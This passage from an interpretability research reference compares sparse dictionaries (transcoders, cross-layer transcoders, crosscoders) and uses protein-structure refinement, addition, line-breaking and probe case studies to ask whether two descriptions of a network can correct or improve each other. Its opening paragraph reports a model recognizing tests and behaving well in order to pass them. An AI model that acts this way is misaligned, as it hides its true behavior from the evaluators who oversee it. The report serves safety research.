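Some questions can be answered without a dictionary. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) discusses Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted one vector associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. This showed that the original result was misleading, but it didn't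 explain how the model recognized the tests, and Nanda and colleagues note that it only partly solved the problem.

### What another dictionary costs

The number of learned parameters gives a rough idea of how expensive a dictionary is to train. If the residual stream has d dimensions, each feature of an ordinary transcoder has one input direction and one output direction, or 2d numbers. A CLT feature also needs output directions for all later layers. In a model with L layers, with equally many features in each, the average is

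parameters per CLT feature = d × (1 + (L + 1)/2)

This gives 10.5d parameters per feature for 18 layers, about five times as many as for an ordinary transcoder feature, and 19.5d for 36 layers, almost ten times as many. A basic crosscoder that covers four layers needs 8d per feature, compared with 2d for an SAE. Training compute does not have to rise in exact proportion, because only a few features are active on each token.

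Researchers have to pay to train a dictionary only once per model, and they can share the result. Google DeepMind has already trained dictionaries for Gemma 3, so someone who studies that model can try a second one at little expense. A company that wants to explain each new model it releases has to train new dictionaries every time. Even individuals can afford the training for a small model. *Tracing Feature Circuits*, by the LessWrong contributor nuppal (2026), describes replacing the parts of GPT-2 with three kinds of transcoder: one for where the heads attend, one for what they copy, and one for the MLPs.

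People also have to interpret the results anew for each prompt. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), it took a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. A second dictionary could make this much harder. If it raised the number of nodes from 100 to 200, the number of pairs that might be connected would rise from 4,950 to 19,900. AI could reduce the work, but someone would still have to check whether the additional connections were real.

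Dictionaries may also be less necessary than most researchers have assumed. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread the early evidence for superposition and that researchers can study most neurons directly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports this with findings that MLP neurons are sparse, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that researchers can predict when they fire. If the hypothesis holds up, there would be less reason to combine dictionaries, since neurons are parts of the network itself, but an explanation would still have to connect the MLPs with attention.

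The largest interpretability teams have changed their priorities. Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had also shifted substantially. It had focused mainly on fully understanding networks by decomposing them into components. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction.

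This suggests that complete decomposition has become a lower priority, but it doesn't show how much either company still spends on circuit tracing. Anthropic still researches how features interact. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) decomposes a one-layer transformer to study which connections between features help the model. The change in priorities is also weak evidence against integration itself. One reason Lindsey gives for it is the growing need to investigate the causes of misaligned behavior, and one description may not be enough to explain why a model did something harmful on a particular occasion.

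## Whether conflicts between dictionaries can be corrected

Keeping two descriptions of a model separate does little harm as long as they agree. On the prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen, the graph from the separate transcoders included a step from Copenhagen to Denmark, but the graph from the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) did not. The network either takes this step or doesn't, so at least one of the graphs is misleading. If researchers can use each dictionary to find the other's mistakes, they have a good reason to train both. If they can't, a second dictionary may leave them with two conflicting causal accounts and no way to choose between them.

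### One protein structure from two kinds of data

Mitchell's model case of mutual correction is the joint refinement of protein structures. A protein is a long chain of atoms folded into a particular shape, and biologists usually determine the shape in one of two ways. In X-ray crystallography, they grow a crystal of the protein and record how it scatters X-rays. In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), they typically keep the protein in solution, place it in a magnetic field and measure signals from its atomic nuclei. The results often differ. Mitchell cites a comparison of 109 nearly identical proteins in which the structures from the two methods were on average "surprisingly dissimilar".

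Schirò, Carlon and colleagues (2020), in *On the complementarity of X-ray and NMR data*, explain what each method captures. X-rays scatter from electrons. They show the molecule's overall shape first, and the positions of individual atoms only as the data improve. Hydrogen atoms barely show up, so crystallographers mostly place them by rule. NMR often starts from the hydrogen atoms. It gives precise distances between atoms and directions of bonds, but researchers must build the overall shape from many of these local measurements.

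Each method also introduces distortions. Molecules in a crystal press against their neighbors, which can bend them, and parts that move in solution may be still in the crystal. NMR signals average over any motion, so they may not correspond to a single shape.

Rinaldelli and colleagues (2014), in *Simultaneous use of solution NMR and X-ray data in REFMAC5*, extended a standard crystallography program to fit one structure to both kinds of data. Most of their NMR data depend on the directions of bonds. They measured the misfit to these data as

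Q = √(Σ(observed − calculated)² / Σ observed²)

so a Q of 0 means a perfect fit. They first fitted the structure to the X-ray data alone. Then they added the NMR data and increased their weight for as long as the fit to the X-ray data and the bond lengths and angles stayed about as good as before. To monitor the X-ray fit, they used the free R factor, which measures the misfit to a small share of the X-ray data that the program leaves out of the fitting. They counted the joint fit as good if Q fell below about 0.2.

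| Protein | Q, X-ray data only | Q, both data sets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMP-1 (catalytic domain) | 0.414 | 0.160 | One structure fits both |
| Ubiquitin | 0.360 | 0.121 | One structure fits both |
| GB3 | 0.146 | 0.081 | One structure fits both |
| Calmodulin | 0.398 | 0.308 | No single structure fits both |
| Calmodulin with a peptide | 0.540 | 0.201 | Borderline |

The free R factor rose by at most 0.005 for any of the five. Very small changes were enough to reconcile the data in the first three cases. The backbone of MMP-1 moved by an average of 0.039 ångströms, a few percent of the length of a chemical bond. *Joint X-ray/NMR structure refinement of multidomain/multisubunit systems* (Carlon, Ravera and colleagues, 2018) describes such discrepancies as apparent rather than real. The X-ray data may not have been precise enough to place the atoms that NMR detects.

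For calmodulin, the fit failed. Earlier work had already shown that some of its helices are in different positions in solution than in the crystal. With the peptide attached, letting the solution structure depart from the crystal structure could lower Q to 0.14, which suggests a smaller but real difference.

A failed fit can also show that a protein has different shapes in the crystal and in solution, which neither data set could show alone, and can help locate the difference. Schirò and colleagues tried joint refinement on four kinds of crystal of lysozyme, a protein from egg white. It worked for two of them and failed for the two in which the molecules are packed most tightly. The worst misfits tended to be at or near places where neighboring molecules touch. One of the failures was the crystal with the most detailed X-ray data, so better crystallography would not have solved the problem.

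However, a failed fit does not by itself show which method is wrong. Mitchell notes that if no structure is compatible with both data sets, the true structure may fit the X-ray data, the NMR data or neither. Schirò and colleagues had to examine the contacts between molecules to find a likely cause of the failed fit.

A successful fit also means little unless something limits what the program may change. Rinaldelli and colleagues warn that if bonds can bend freely, the program can make any crystal data agree with any NMR data, but the resulting structure no longer makes chemical sense. The table that combined a transcoder with an SAE had a similar weakness because its error terms could absorb any disagreement.

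### Running the disputed intervention

The analogue for networks that follows is this reference's own. To compare two dictionaries on one behavior, a researcher would:

1. fix the prompt and the quantity to be explained, such as one logit;
2. choose a change to the original network's activations at one site;
3. calculate from each dictionary what the change should do;
4. make the change in the original network and compare the result with both predictions.

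The change must be made to the activations because the dictionaries have different features. A Denmark feature can't be switched off in a CLT that lacks one, but any dictionary that reads the residual stream can be used to predict the effect of subtracting a particular vector.

The hand-built network that checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d provides a simple example. With a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, its first layer sets e and g to 1, and its second layer computes i = ReLU(1 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 1. If a researcher sets e to 0 between the two layers, the CLT predicts that i stays at 1, because its features go directly from the inputs to the answer. A second-layer transcoder that adds up the four comparisons predicts 0. The network gives ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0, so the CLT's prediction is wrong.

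Biologists have no equivalent of the last step. Mitchell says that there is "no third perspective" from which to judge X-ray and NMR structures, because scientists have only the data from their instruments. In a neural network, however, researchers can read every activation, change any of them and measure exactly what happens. This makes the second dictionary less important as evidence, but it is still useful for deciding what to test, because someone who had only the CLT would have had no reason to set e to 0.

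Changing the prompt is a weaker test than changing activations. In the online discussion of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a reader suggested testing whether the CLT still matched the hand-built network on inputs other than +1 and −1. One of the researchers replied that different methods can agree even on unfamiliar inputs. For example, repeated addition and the multiplication method taught in school always give the same product.

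Even an exact measurement depends on the choice of intervention. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that affected its answers to two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27 percent. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, so the model seems to need their signal but not to get information about any particular city from it. Two dictionaries could appear to conflict only because one team set activations to zero and the other replaced them with activations from other questions.

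Some evidence for this kind of correction comes from a real language model. The researchers who made the hand-built network also studied how Gemma 2 2B recites a software license. In the separate transcoders, they found abstract features that could steer the model but were missing from the CLT. This suggests the CLT missed something, but steering shows only that the network responds to a direction, not that it used the direction on that prompt. Removing the feature where it is naturally active would be a stricter test.

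### Explanations that all pass the same tests

Interventions can correct a dictionary only if rival explanations predict different results. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether rival explanations do so in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They call two explanations incompatible if both explain the same behavior and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

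Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways:

- **Starting from the network**, they tried every circuit (a subset of the neurons and connections) and kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then listed the logic gates that each neuron could represent. This gave 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations.
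- **Starting from an algorithm**, they took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. To test each placement, they replaced the activations of these neurons with those from another input and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 placements that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

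When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations for the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so networks with many tasks may have fewer rival explanations. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

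These numbers combine different kinds of conflict, so they may not be as bad for mutual correction as they look. Two of the 85 circuits might be routes that the network uses at the same time. Each can compute XOR without the other, but an explanation of the whole network has to include both contributions, which researchers can measure. Combining the two circuits resolves this kind of conflict.

Conflicts over what a neuron represents are harder to resolve. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. With a cutoff of 0.25 the neuron computes OR, and with 0.75 it computes AND. Both labels fit the same activations, so measuring them again cannot show which is right. Dictionaries are probably less prone to this ambiguity, because their features have graded activations and predict the size of an effect as well as its presence. Méloux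 and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring that an explanation account for all of the network's states and that any omissions be justified.

Researchers also find pairs of circuits in language models that both preserve the model's performance but share few connections. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this strong non-uniqueness. Such differences may not matter much. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model reads A B C D, later reads A B C again, and has to produce D. They extracted 75 circuits from five models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, varying how common the copied tokens were in the training text and repeating each extraction three times.

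The circuits differed in structure, even between repeats, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished them. The search method therefore seems to choose somewhat arbitrarily among redundant connections. The study did not examine individual features, so it does not show that conflicts between dictionaries have the same cause.

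Redundancy can also make two incomplete explanations look correct. In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions with an intermediate step, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. When Yavuz set 12 neurons to the activations they have when the model is asked for the main character, the answer usually changed from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. Among the questions where the full group reversed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it on 3 of 10 questions for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third.

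If two dictionaries identified different subsets of neurons that can each change the answer, both would pass an intervention test, even though neither subset is the only one that can. Testing the subsets separately and together would reveal this. Such alternatives were less common when the model was confident (4 of 13 cases) than when it was not (13 of 15), although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. Confident answers may therefore be better cases for comparing dictionaries.

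### Two accounts of "greater than"

GPT-2's completion of "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" is a good candidate for mutual correction, because the earlier neuron-level account did not depend on a dictionary. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 589,824 features. For about 100 starting years, it calculated how much the influential features raised or lowered the model's score for every possible end year.

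Besides the large-number feature and the very narrow ones, Goodfire found features with no clear counterpart among the neurons. One promotes even end years after odd starting years, and in other texts it is active in phrases such as "pros and cons". Another promotes multiples of 5. A third is active only for starting years below 27. It promotes small numbers and suppresses large ones, which is roughly the opposite of what the task requires.

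This may not be a conflict. If one feature handles starting years from 6 to 14 and others handle later ranges, their total could have a cutoff that moves with the starting year even though no single feature has one. Adding up all the features' contributions for each starting year would show whether this happens. If the total matches the neurons' total, the two accounts divide the same contribution differently, as the transcoder and the SAE did in the earlier table. Goodfire examined features one at a time and suggests this may have hidden how they work together.

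There could still be a real conflict over a single feature. The large-number feature, in layer 8, promotes 62 even after a war that began in 1790. If the CLT is right, some of the network's computation favors this impossible year and other features have to override it. Subtracting what the feature writes would not test that claim, because it would lower the logit for 62 whether or not the network computes anything like the feature.

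A better test would remove from the stream entering layer 8's MLP the direction that the feature reads, and let the original MLPs run. If the feature describes a real computation, the logits for all years above 60 should fall by about the predicted amount. If only those above 90 fall, the neuron account is closer to the truth. Goodfire's comparison used calculated contributions, so it doesn't settle which account is better.

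### Features that are close to single neurons

Neurons could help settle such disputes more generally, because they are the same whichever dictionary a researcher uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski found many features in 13 transcoders that were close copies of single neurons. They counted a feature as matching a neuron if its input and output directions were both close to that neuron's, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Matching features accounted for around half of all feature activations in late layers.

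The two descriptions support each other where they match. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched these neurons, and removing the features' contributions lowered the model's addition accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. Other features that wrote to the same part of the stream had no strong effect.

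The features without a matching neuron are more doubtful. One way to check them is to compare the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. The Jacobian is a matrix of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input, so a transcoder that works like the MLP should have a similar one. For a transcoder in Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The features that matched neurons reached 0.3 alone, while all the others together reached only 0.05.

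Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, the features that appeared in both accounted for only 30 percent of activations, and most of these shared features matched neurons. With a million features, the share was 14 percent.

This gives researchers a baseline for judging conflicts. If a transcoder differs from a retrained copy in most of its active features, its difference from a CLT may reveal nothing about the CLT. In the protein studies, a discrepancy counted as real only if it was larger than the experimental uncertainty. By the same standard, the Denmark feature would be better evidence against the CLT if it appeared in several retrained transcoders. The baseline may exaggerate the problem, though, because two dictionaries can divide the same information differently and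 still predict the same effects.

Transcoder features are sometimes a better description than neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect particular two-word phrases, and found one in the transcoder for about 76 percent of the phrases but almost none among the neurons. On a prompt about translating the Russian word for "red", the model used three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things, and transcoder features that combined a few neurons picked out "red" more cleanly. Transcoders can therefore help clarify what a neuron is doing on a particular prompt, even though neurons can also help correct a transcoder's account of what the MLP computes. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the network itself represents these additional features.

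Their results for CLTs are preliminary. In two CLTs, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. This fits the suspicion that CLTs skip steps, but a feature that several layers compute jointly would not resemble a single neuron either, and CLTs are designed to represent such features.

### What would settle the question

Joint refinement requires both showing that one dictionary is wrong about a prompt and changing that dictionary so that it fits better. Olah demonstrated a way to make such a change in the toy network that computes absolute values, where a transcoder had learned a false feature. Adding a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's removed the false feature without a second dictionary. Olah expects that a perfect match between the Jacobians would be undesirable in real models, because superposition adds small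 effects to the Jacobian that a good description should ignore.

A decisive test would use many prompts on which a CLT and separate transcoders predict clearly different effects of the same intervention, with differences larger than those between retrained copies of either. Researchers would run half of the interventions on the original network, use the results to retrain both dictionaries, and check the new predictions against the other half. The second half would serve the same purpose as the X-ray data behind the free R factor. None of the studies above did this on a language model. The possible results would have different implications:

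| Result on the second half | Implication |
|---|---|
| Each dictionary was right about some disputes, and both improve | They can correct each other |
| One dictionary was right nearly every time | Researchers should use that one |
| Both were often wrong and do not improve | The problem lies in something they share, such as frozen attention |
| Both predict well but still show different steps | Interventions of this kind cannot settle the conflict |

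The last result would be closest to what Méloux and colleagues found in small networks. It would also support Deulofeu and Suárez's claim that integration is sometimes unattainable, and would do so better than their own example of stem cells.

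## Whether a second description improves the explanation of a behavior

Two descriptions of a network can also both be right. Having both is then useful only if researchers can use them to explain or predict something that they could not with the better one alone. Researchers have already described a few behaviors of language models in more than one way, so one can check whether the second description helped.

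### Features for 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to "calc: 36+59=". To find out what the graph's features did, they gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation on a 100-by-100 grid. A feature that responds to sums of about 92 appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds only when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9 appears as regularly spaced dots.

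The graph contains three main kinds of features:

- operand features, which respond to one of the two numbers, for example to its final digit or its approximate size;
- the lookup features mentioned earlier, which respond to a combination of the two;
- sum features, which respond to a property of the result, such as ending in 5 or being close to 92.

Haiku works out the final digit and the approximate size of the sum on separate paths. On one path, the final digits 6 and 9 activate a lookup feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. On the others, features that represent the two numbers more roughly lead to a sum of about 92. 95 is the only number within four of 92 that ends in 5.

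Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing groups of features. When they reversed the feature for a first number ending in 6, the rest of the final-digit path weakened but the size path stayed mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, which has the correct first digit and the final digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the feature for the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. Haiku answered 91. They warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The evidence that the two paths are separate is stronger than the evidence for any account of what the model does when one of them fails.

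To look beyond this one sum, they also took the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts and calculated the connections between them directly from the weights. Most of these connections made sense, and they linked operand features to lookup features and lookup features to sum features, as in the graph. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last few layers.

### Numbers as positions on a clock

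Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. They studied three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modeled the residual stream at a number a as

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a matrix that they fitted to the model's activations. The first entry places numbers along a line, and each period T adds a circle, which makes nine entries in total. They call this shape a generalized helix. The circle with period 10 works like a clock with ten hours, on which 36, 46 and 56 all have the same position.

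A model can add two numbers on such a clock by adding their angles. With period 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. The total is 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5. With period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number. They replaced the activations at that number with those for the right one and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. At the best layer, the real activations raised it by 8.34 and the fitted helix by 7.21. A standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a fitted polynomial by 3.09. So the helix preserves most of the information the model uses for addition.

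They also found where the steps happen. In GPT-J, a small number of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. What they could not find was how the MLPs combine the two helices. They suspect that the model uses an identity such as

cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b)

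but they were unable to isolate this calculation in the network.

### Complementary but not joined

Ameisen and colleagues call the two studies complementary. Both found that the model calculates the final digit and the approximate size of the sum separately, then combines them at the end, and some features in Haiku have activation plots like those of neurons in GPT-J. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) nevertheless groups the clock with the view that models add by an algorithm, and contrasts this with the view that they use a "bag of heuristics". Ameisen and colleagues say their own findings broadly agree with the second view.

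The accounts also differ in detail. Some important features in Haiku respond to numbers that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and a small set of periodic components can't describe them. Ameisen and colleagues think this fits with the helix being only an approximation. They also suspect that some of their own less important features, which are roughly periodic and hard to interpret, are artifacts of the periodic way the model represents numbers. Each description is therefore a reason to doubt part of the other, but neither group tested these doubts.

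A more basic problem is that the two studies are about different models. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect models that split numbers into separate digits to need extra steps. Even among the three models they studied, the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama than in the other two, and they acknowledge that the clock may be only one of several methods a model uses. The studies are evidence about how language models tend to add, but they don't explain why Haiku answered 95.

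The accounts might still complement each other, although this is the report's own suggestion. The identity above contains products such as cos(a) cos(b), and an MLP can't form products just by adding its inputs. It could approximate them with many units that each respond to a particular combination of a and b, as lookup features do. If so, the CLT describes how the model computes the products, which the clock account leaves out.

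A researcher could test this in any model that has both a CLT and a fitted helix. Suppressing the lookup features for final digits should remove the period-10 part of the sum's helix and leave most of the period-100 part. This prediction needs both descriptions, because only the CLT includes lookup features and only the clock includes periods. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the lookup feature for 6 and 9, Haiku's answers spread over a range of about 5. That roughly fits the prediction, but they did not measure any periodic components.

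Researchers have come closer to combining the accounts in Llama 3.1 8B. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traces addition in this model to the 28 neurons mentioned earlier, which write to components with periods from 2 to 100. The model also uses this mechanism for questions about hours, days and months. To find the month six months after August, for instance, it would compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February.

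Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced addition accuracy to 23.6 percent, a slightly larger effect than Shabalin and Piotrowski got by removing 87 transcoder features. The transcoder description supports the earlier account but does not improve on it, since it uses three times as many parts. Combining the two does suggest a new test. If the 87 features describe the same mechanism, removing them should also damage the model's answers about months. The experiment on addition does not show whether it does.

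### Breaking lines of text

In the second case, researchers used several descriptions together from the start. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, and models trained on them learn when to start a new line. A model receives only tokens, which vary in length and come with no character counts, so it can't see the margin as a person can. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published online in October 2025, explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks.

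In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and the word "aluminum" would make it 51, so Haiku correctly predicts a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits, and Haiku writes it.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism without a dictionary, by training probes and swapping activations, and made little progress. They trained probes for the wrong quantities because they did not know they needed to distinguish the line's width from the current position in it. They then built an attribution graph from the features of a weakly causal crosscoder with 10 million features. The graph contained features for the width of the previous line, the current position, the distance to the limit, the next word and the line break itself.

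The features alone were confusing too. Dozens of them seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and ordinary examples of text did not show how they differed. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped a collection of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five, and measured when each feature was active. Ten features tracked the position in the line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges were wider further along the line.

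The overlapping ranges suggested that the features were approximating something continuous. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each position from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variation. The ten features are like markers along this curve. Two or three are active at a time, and their relative strengths show where the current position falls between the markers.

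Two interventions confirmed that Haiku uses the curve. Removing the six dimensions from an early layer made Haiku's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. In the aluminum example, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activations for the true position and added those for another position. This changed whether Haiku broke the line, even when they changed only the six dimensions.

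### What the geometry added

The curve helps to explain how Haiku notices that a line is nearly full. The attention scores showed that some heads compare features for the current position with features for the width of the previous line. Gurnee and colleagues call these boundary heads. A simplified version, with a circle in place of the six-dimensional curve, shows what such a head does. Suppose each character corresponds to an angle φ, so that position i is at iφ and line width k is at kφ. If the head rotates the position forward by ε characters before comparing the two, then

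score = cos((k − i − ε) × φ)

The score is highest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the line width. With φ = 3 degrees, ε = 5 and a width of 50, the score is 1 at position 45 and about 0.26 at position 20. A model that stored position and line width as single numbers could not produce this peak, because comparing them would amount to multiplying them, and the product grows with both.

In Haiku's residual stream, the directions for matching positions and widths are only weakly aligned (cosine similarity of at most about 0.25). After the head's matrices transform them, the similarity is close to 1 when the width is slightly greater than the position. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the position is just short of the width limit.

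After finding one such head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there were others. A head can only average its inputs and multiply them by a matrix, so it can't turn a nearly straight set of inputs into a strongly curved set of outputs. The first head's output was almost a straight line, and was about the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Haiku must distinguish these cases, so other heads had to supply the missing curvature. The researchers found several with different values of ε, whose outputs together distinguish all the relevant distances.

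This is the best example in the three cases of a second description leading to a new finding. It does not quite prove that the dictionary lacked the information, because in principle the connections between individual features, calculated through each head, also contain the rotation. But with ten features for each quantity there would be 100 connections per head, and a researcher would have to notice that they all follow from one shift. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra work a "complexity tax" on descriptions made of separate features.

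The last step is to compare the space remaining on the line with the length of the next word. Haiku represents the two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't. When this boundary was used to score places in real text, a place that needed a line break scored higher than one that didn't in about 91 percent of random pairs. Some mistakes occur because Haiku does not always predict the next word correctly.

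### A visual illusion

In a further test, Gurnee and colleagues changed the prompt but not the model. They looked for other text in which the heads that measure line width behave unusually. These heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In a format that programmers use to list changes to code, they attend instead to the symbols "@@", after which a new line of code may begin.

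The researchers guessed that "@@" would also disrupt Haiku's predictions in ordinary prose. When they inserted it into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and Haiku no longer predicted the line break. They then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79. The few that lowered it a lot were mostly symbols from computer code, and many of them also disrupted the heads' attention.

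This result depends mainly on knowing which heads measure length. The researchers found those heads by combining the attribution graph with the geometry, but someone who had found them another way could have made the same prediction. Because the model ran normally, the result does not depend on frozen attention or on the crosscoder's reconstruction.

### How close this comes to Mitchell's third kind

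On this reference's reading of Mitchell, the line-breaking study is the closest existing case of explanatory concrete integration. It combines several different causes of one output, including token lengths, earlier line breaks and the planned next word. The researchers had no procedure for choosing which tool to use for each step. They used the geometry for counting and features alone for the meaning of the words. They describe their work as an existence proof more than a general recipe, and say that the geometric part takes researchers a lot of time and is hard to apply to concepts less orderly than numbers.

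Unlike the model of Lake Erie, the explanation applies to more than one case, because the same mechanism works for many line widths. But Gurnee and colleagues did not study how Haiku infers the width from several earlier lines of different lengths or how it handles words of more than one token. They also did not calculate how much of the line break's logit their explanation accounts for. They think the mechanism may have been unusually clear because breaking lines is a common task in training that Haiku does well, so less familiar tasks could be harder to explain this way.

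More importantly for the question of combining dictionaries, the study used only one. The crosscoder's features and the curve describe the same activity, so the improvement came from finding a simpler pattern in those features and from examining the attention heads. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports that SAE features in openly available models are also most active at particular positions in a line, but that automatically generated labels often don't describe their role in counting. A second dictionary with similar labels would probably not have made the mechanism easier to find.

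### Explaining a probe's score

A model can represent a concept without expressing it in its output. For example, a report of harassment might quote an insult and continue with the word "removed". An attribution graph for "removed" may not show how the model recognized the insult. To explain such cases, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses Concept-Targeted Attribution, which traces a linear probe's score back through a cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

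The probe is a direction in the residual stream at one layer. The researchers obtained it by subtracting the average activations for negative examples from the average for positive ones. The score for a prompt is the dot product of this direction and the residual stream.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* covers four concepts (toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness) in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each prompt, the researchers built one graph for the probe's score and another for the next token. They then removed the features that appeared in only one of the graphs. These are the results for Gemma:

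| Concept | Original score | Without probe-only features | Without token-only features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (token changed in 0%) | 101.8 (100%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) |

Removing the probe-only features usually changed the probe score a lot but left the next token unchanged, while removing the token-only features did the opposite. The separation was weakest for truthfulness, where removing the features shared by the two graphs lowered the score to 2.9 and changed the token in 67 percent of cases. The reasoning probe was also unusual because its score was negative on all the test prompts.

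In Llama, removing token-only features always changed the token, and removing probe-only features never did. But Llama's truthfulness probe was right only 55 percent of the time, little better than chance, and removing the roughly 11 probe-only features barely changed the probe's score.

This pattern is partly expected. The researchers chose each set of features because it mattered for one target and not for the other, so the experiment mainly confirms that the graphs ranked the features correctly. Features in later layers than the probe cannot affect its score, so any that appear in the token's graph would contribute to the separation automatically. The token-only sets for Gemma were also 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the probe-only sets, and removing any several hundred features might change the next token.

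The graphs were more informative about what the probes detect. Two features in the first layer, which respond to insults and strong expletives, accounted for much of the toxicity probe's score. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared on 87 of 100 prompts and was about equally active for positive and negative reviews. It seems to detect film reviews rather than opinions, which the probe's accuracy of 80 percent does not show on its own.

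The researchers could also predict a probe's accuracy at a given layer from general properties of its graphs, such as how concentrated the influence was. In Gemma, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true accuracies, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer. This links the two methods, but it has limited practical value because measuring a probe's accuracy directly is easier than building the graphs.

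It is less clear whether the probe helps explain the model's behavior. The toxicity score fell by 60 percent but the next token stayed the same, which suggests the score was not needed for that token. It might still matter for a later one, for example if the model goes on to comment on the insult. A researcher would have to let the model write a longer continuation to find out.

### Comparing the three cases

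The six requirements for an integrated explanation show how different these cases are:

| Requirement | Addition (CLT and clock) | Line breaking (features and geometry) | Probe scores (CLT and probe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix one behavior | Not met, because the models differ | Met | Not met, because a score and a token are separate targets |
| Use one unit | Not met | Met only within the attribution graph | Met within each graph but not across them |
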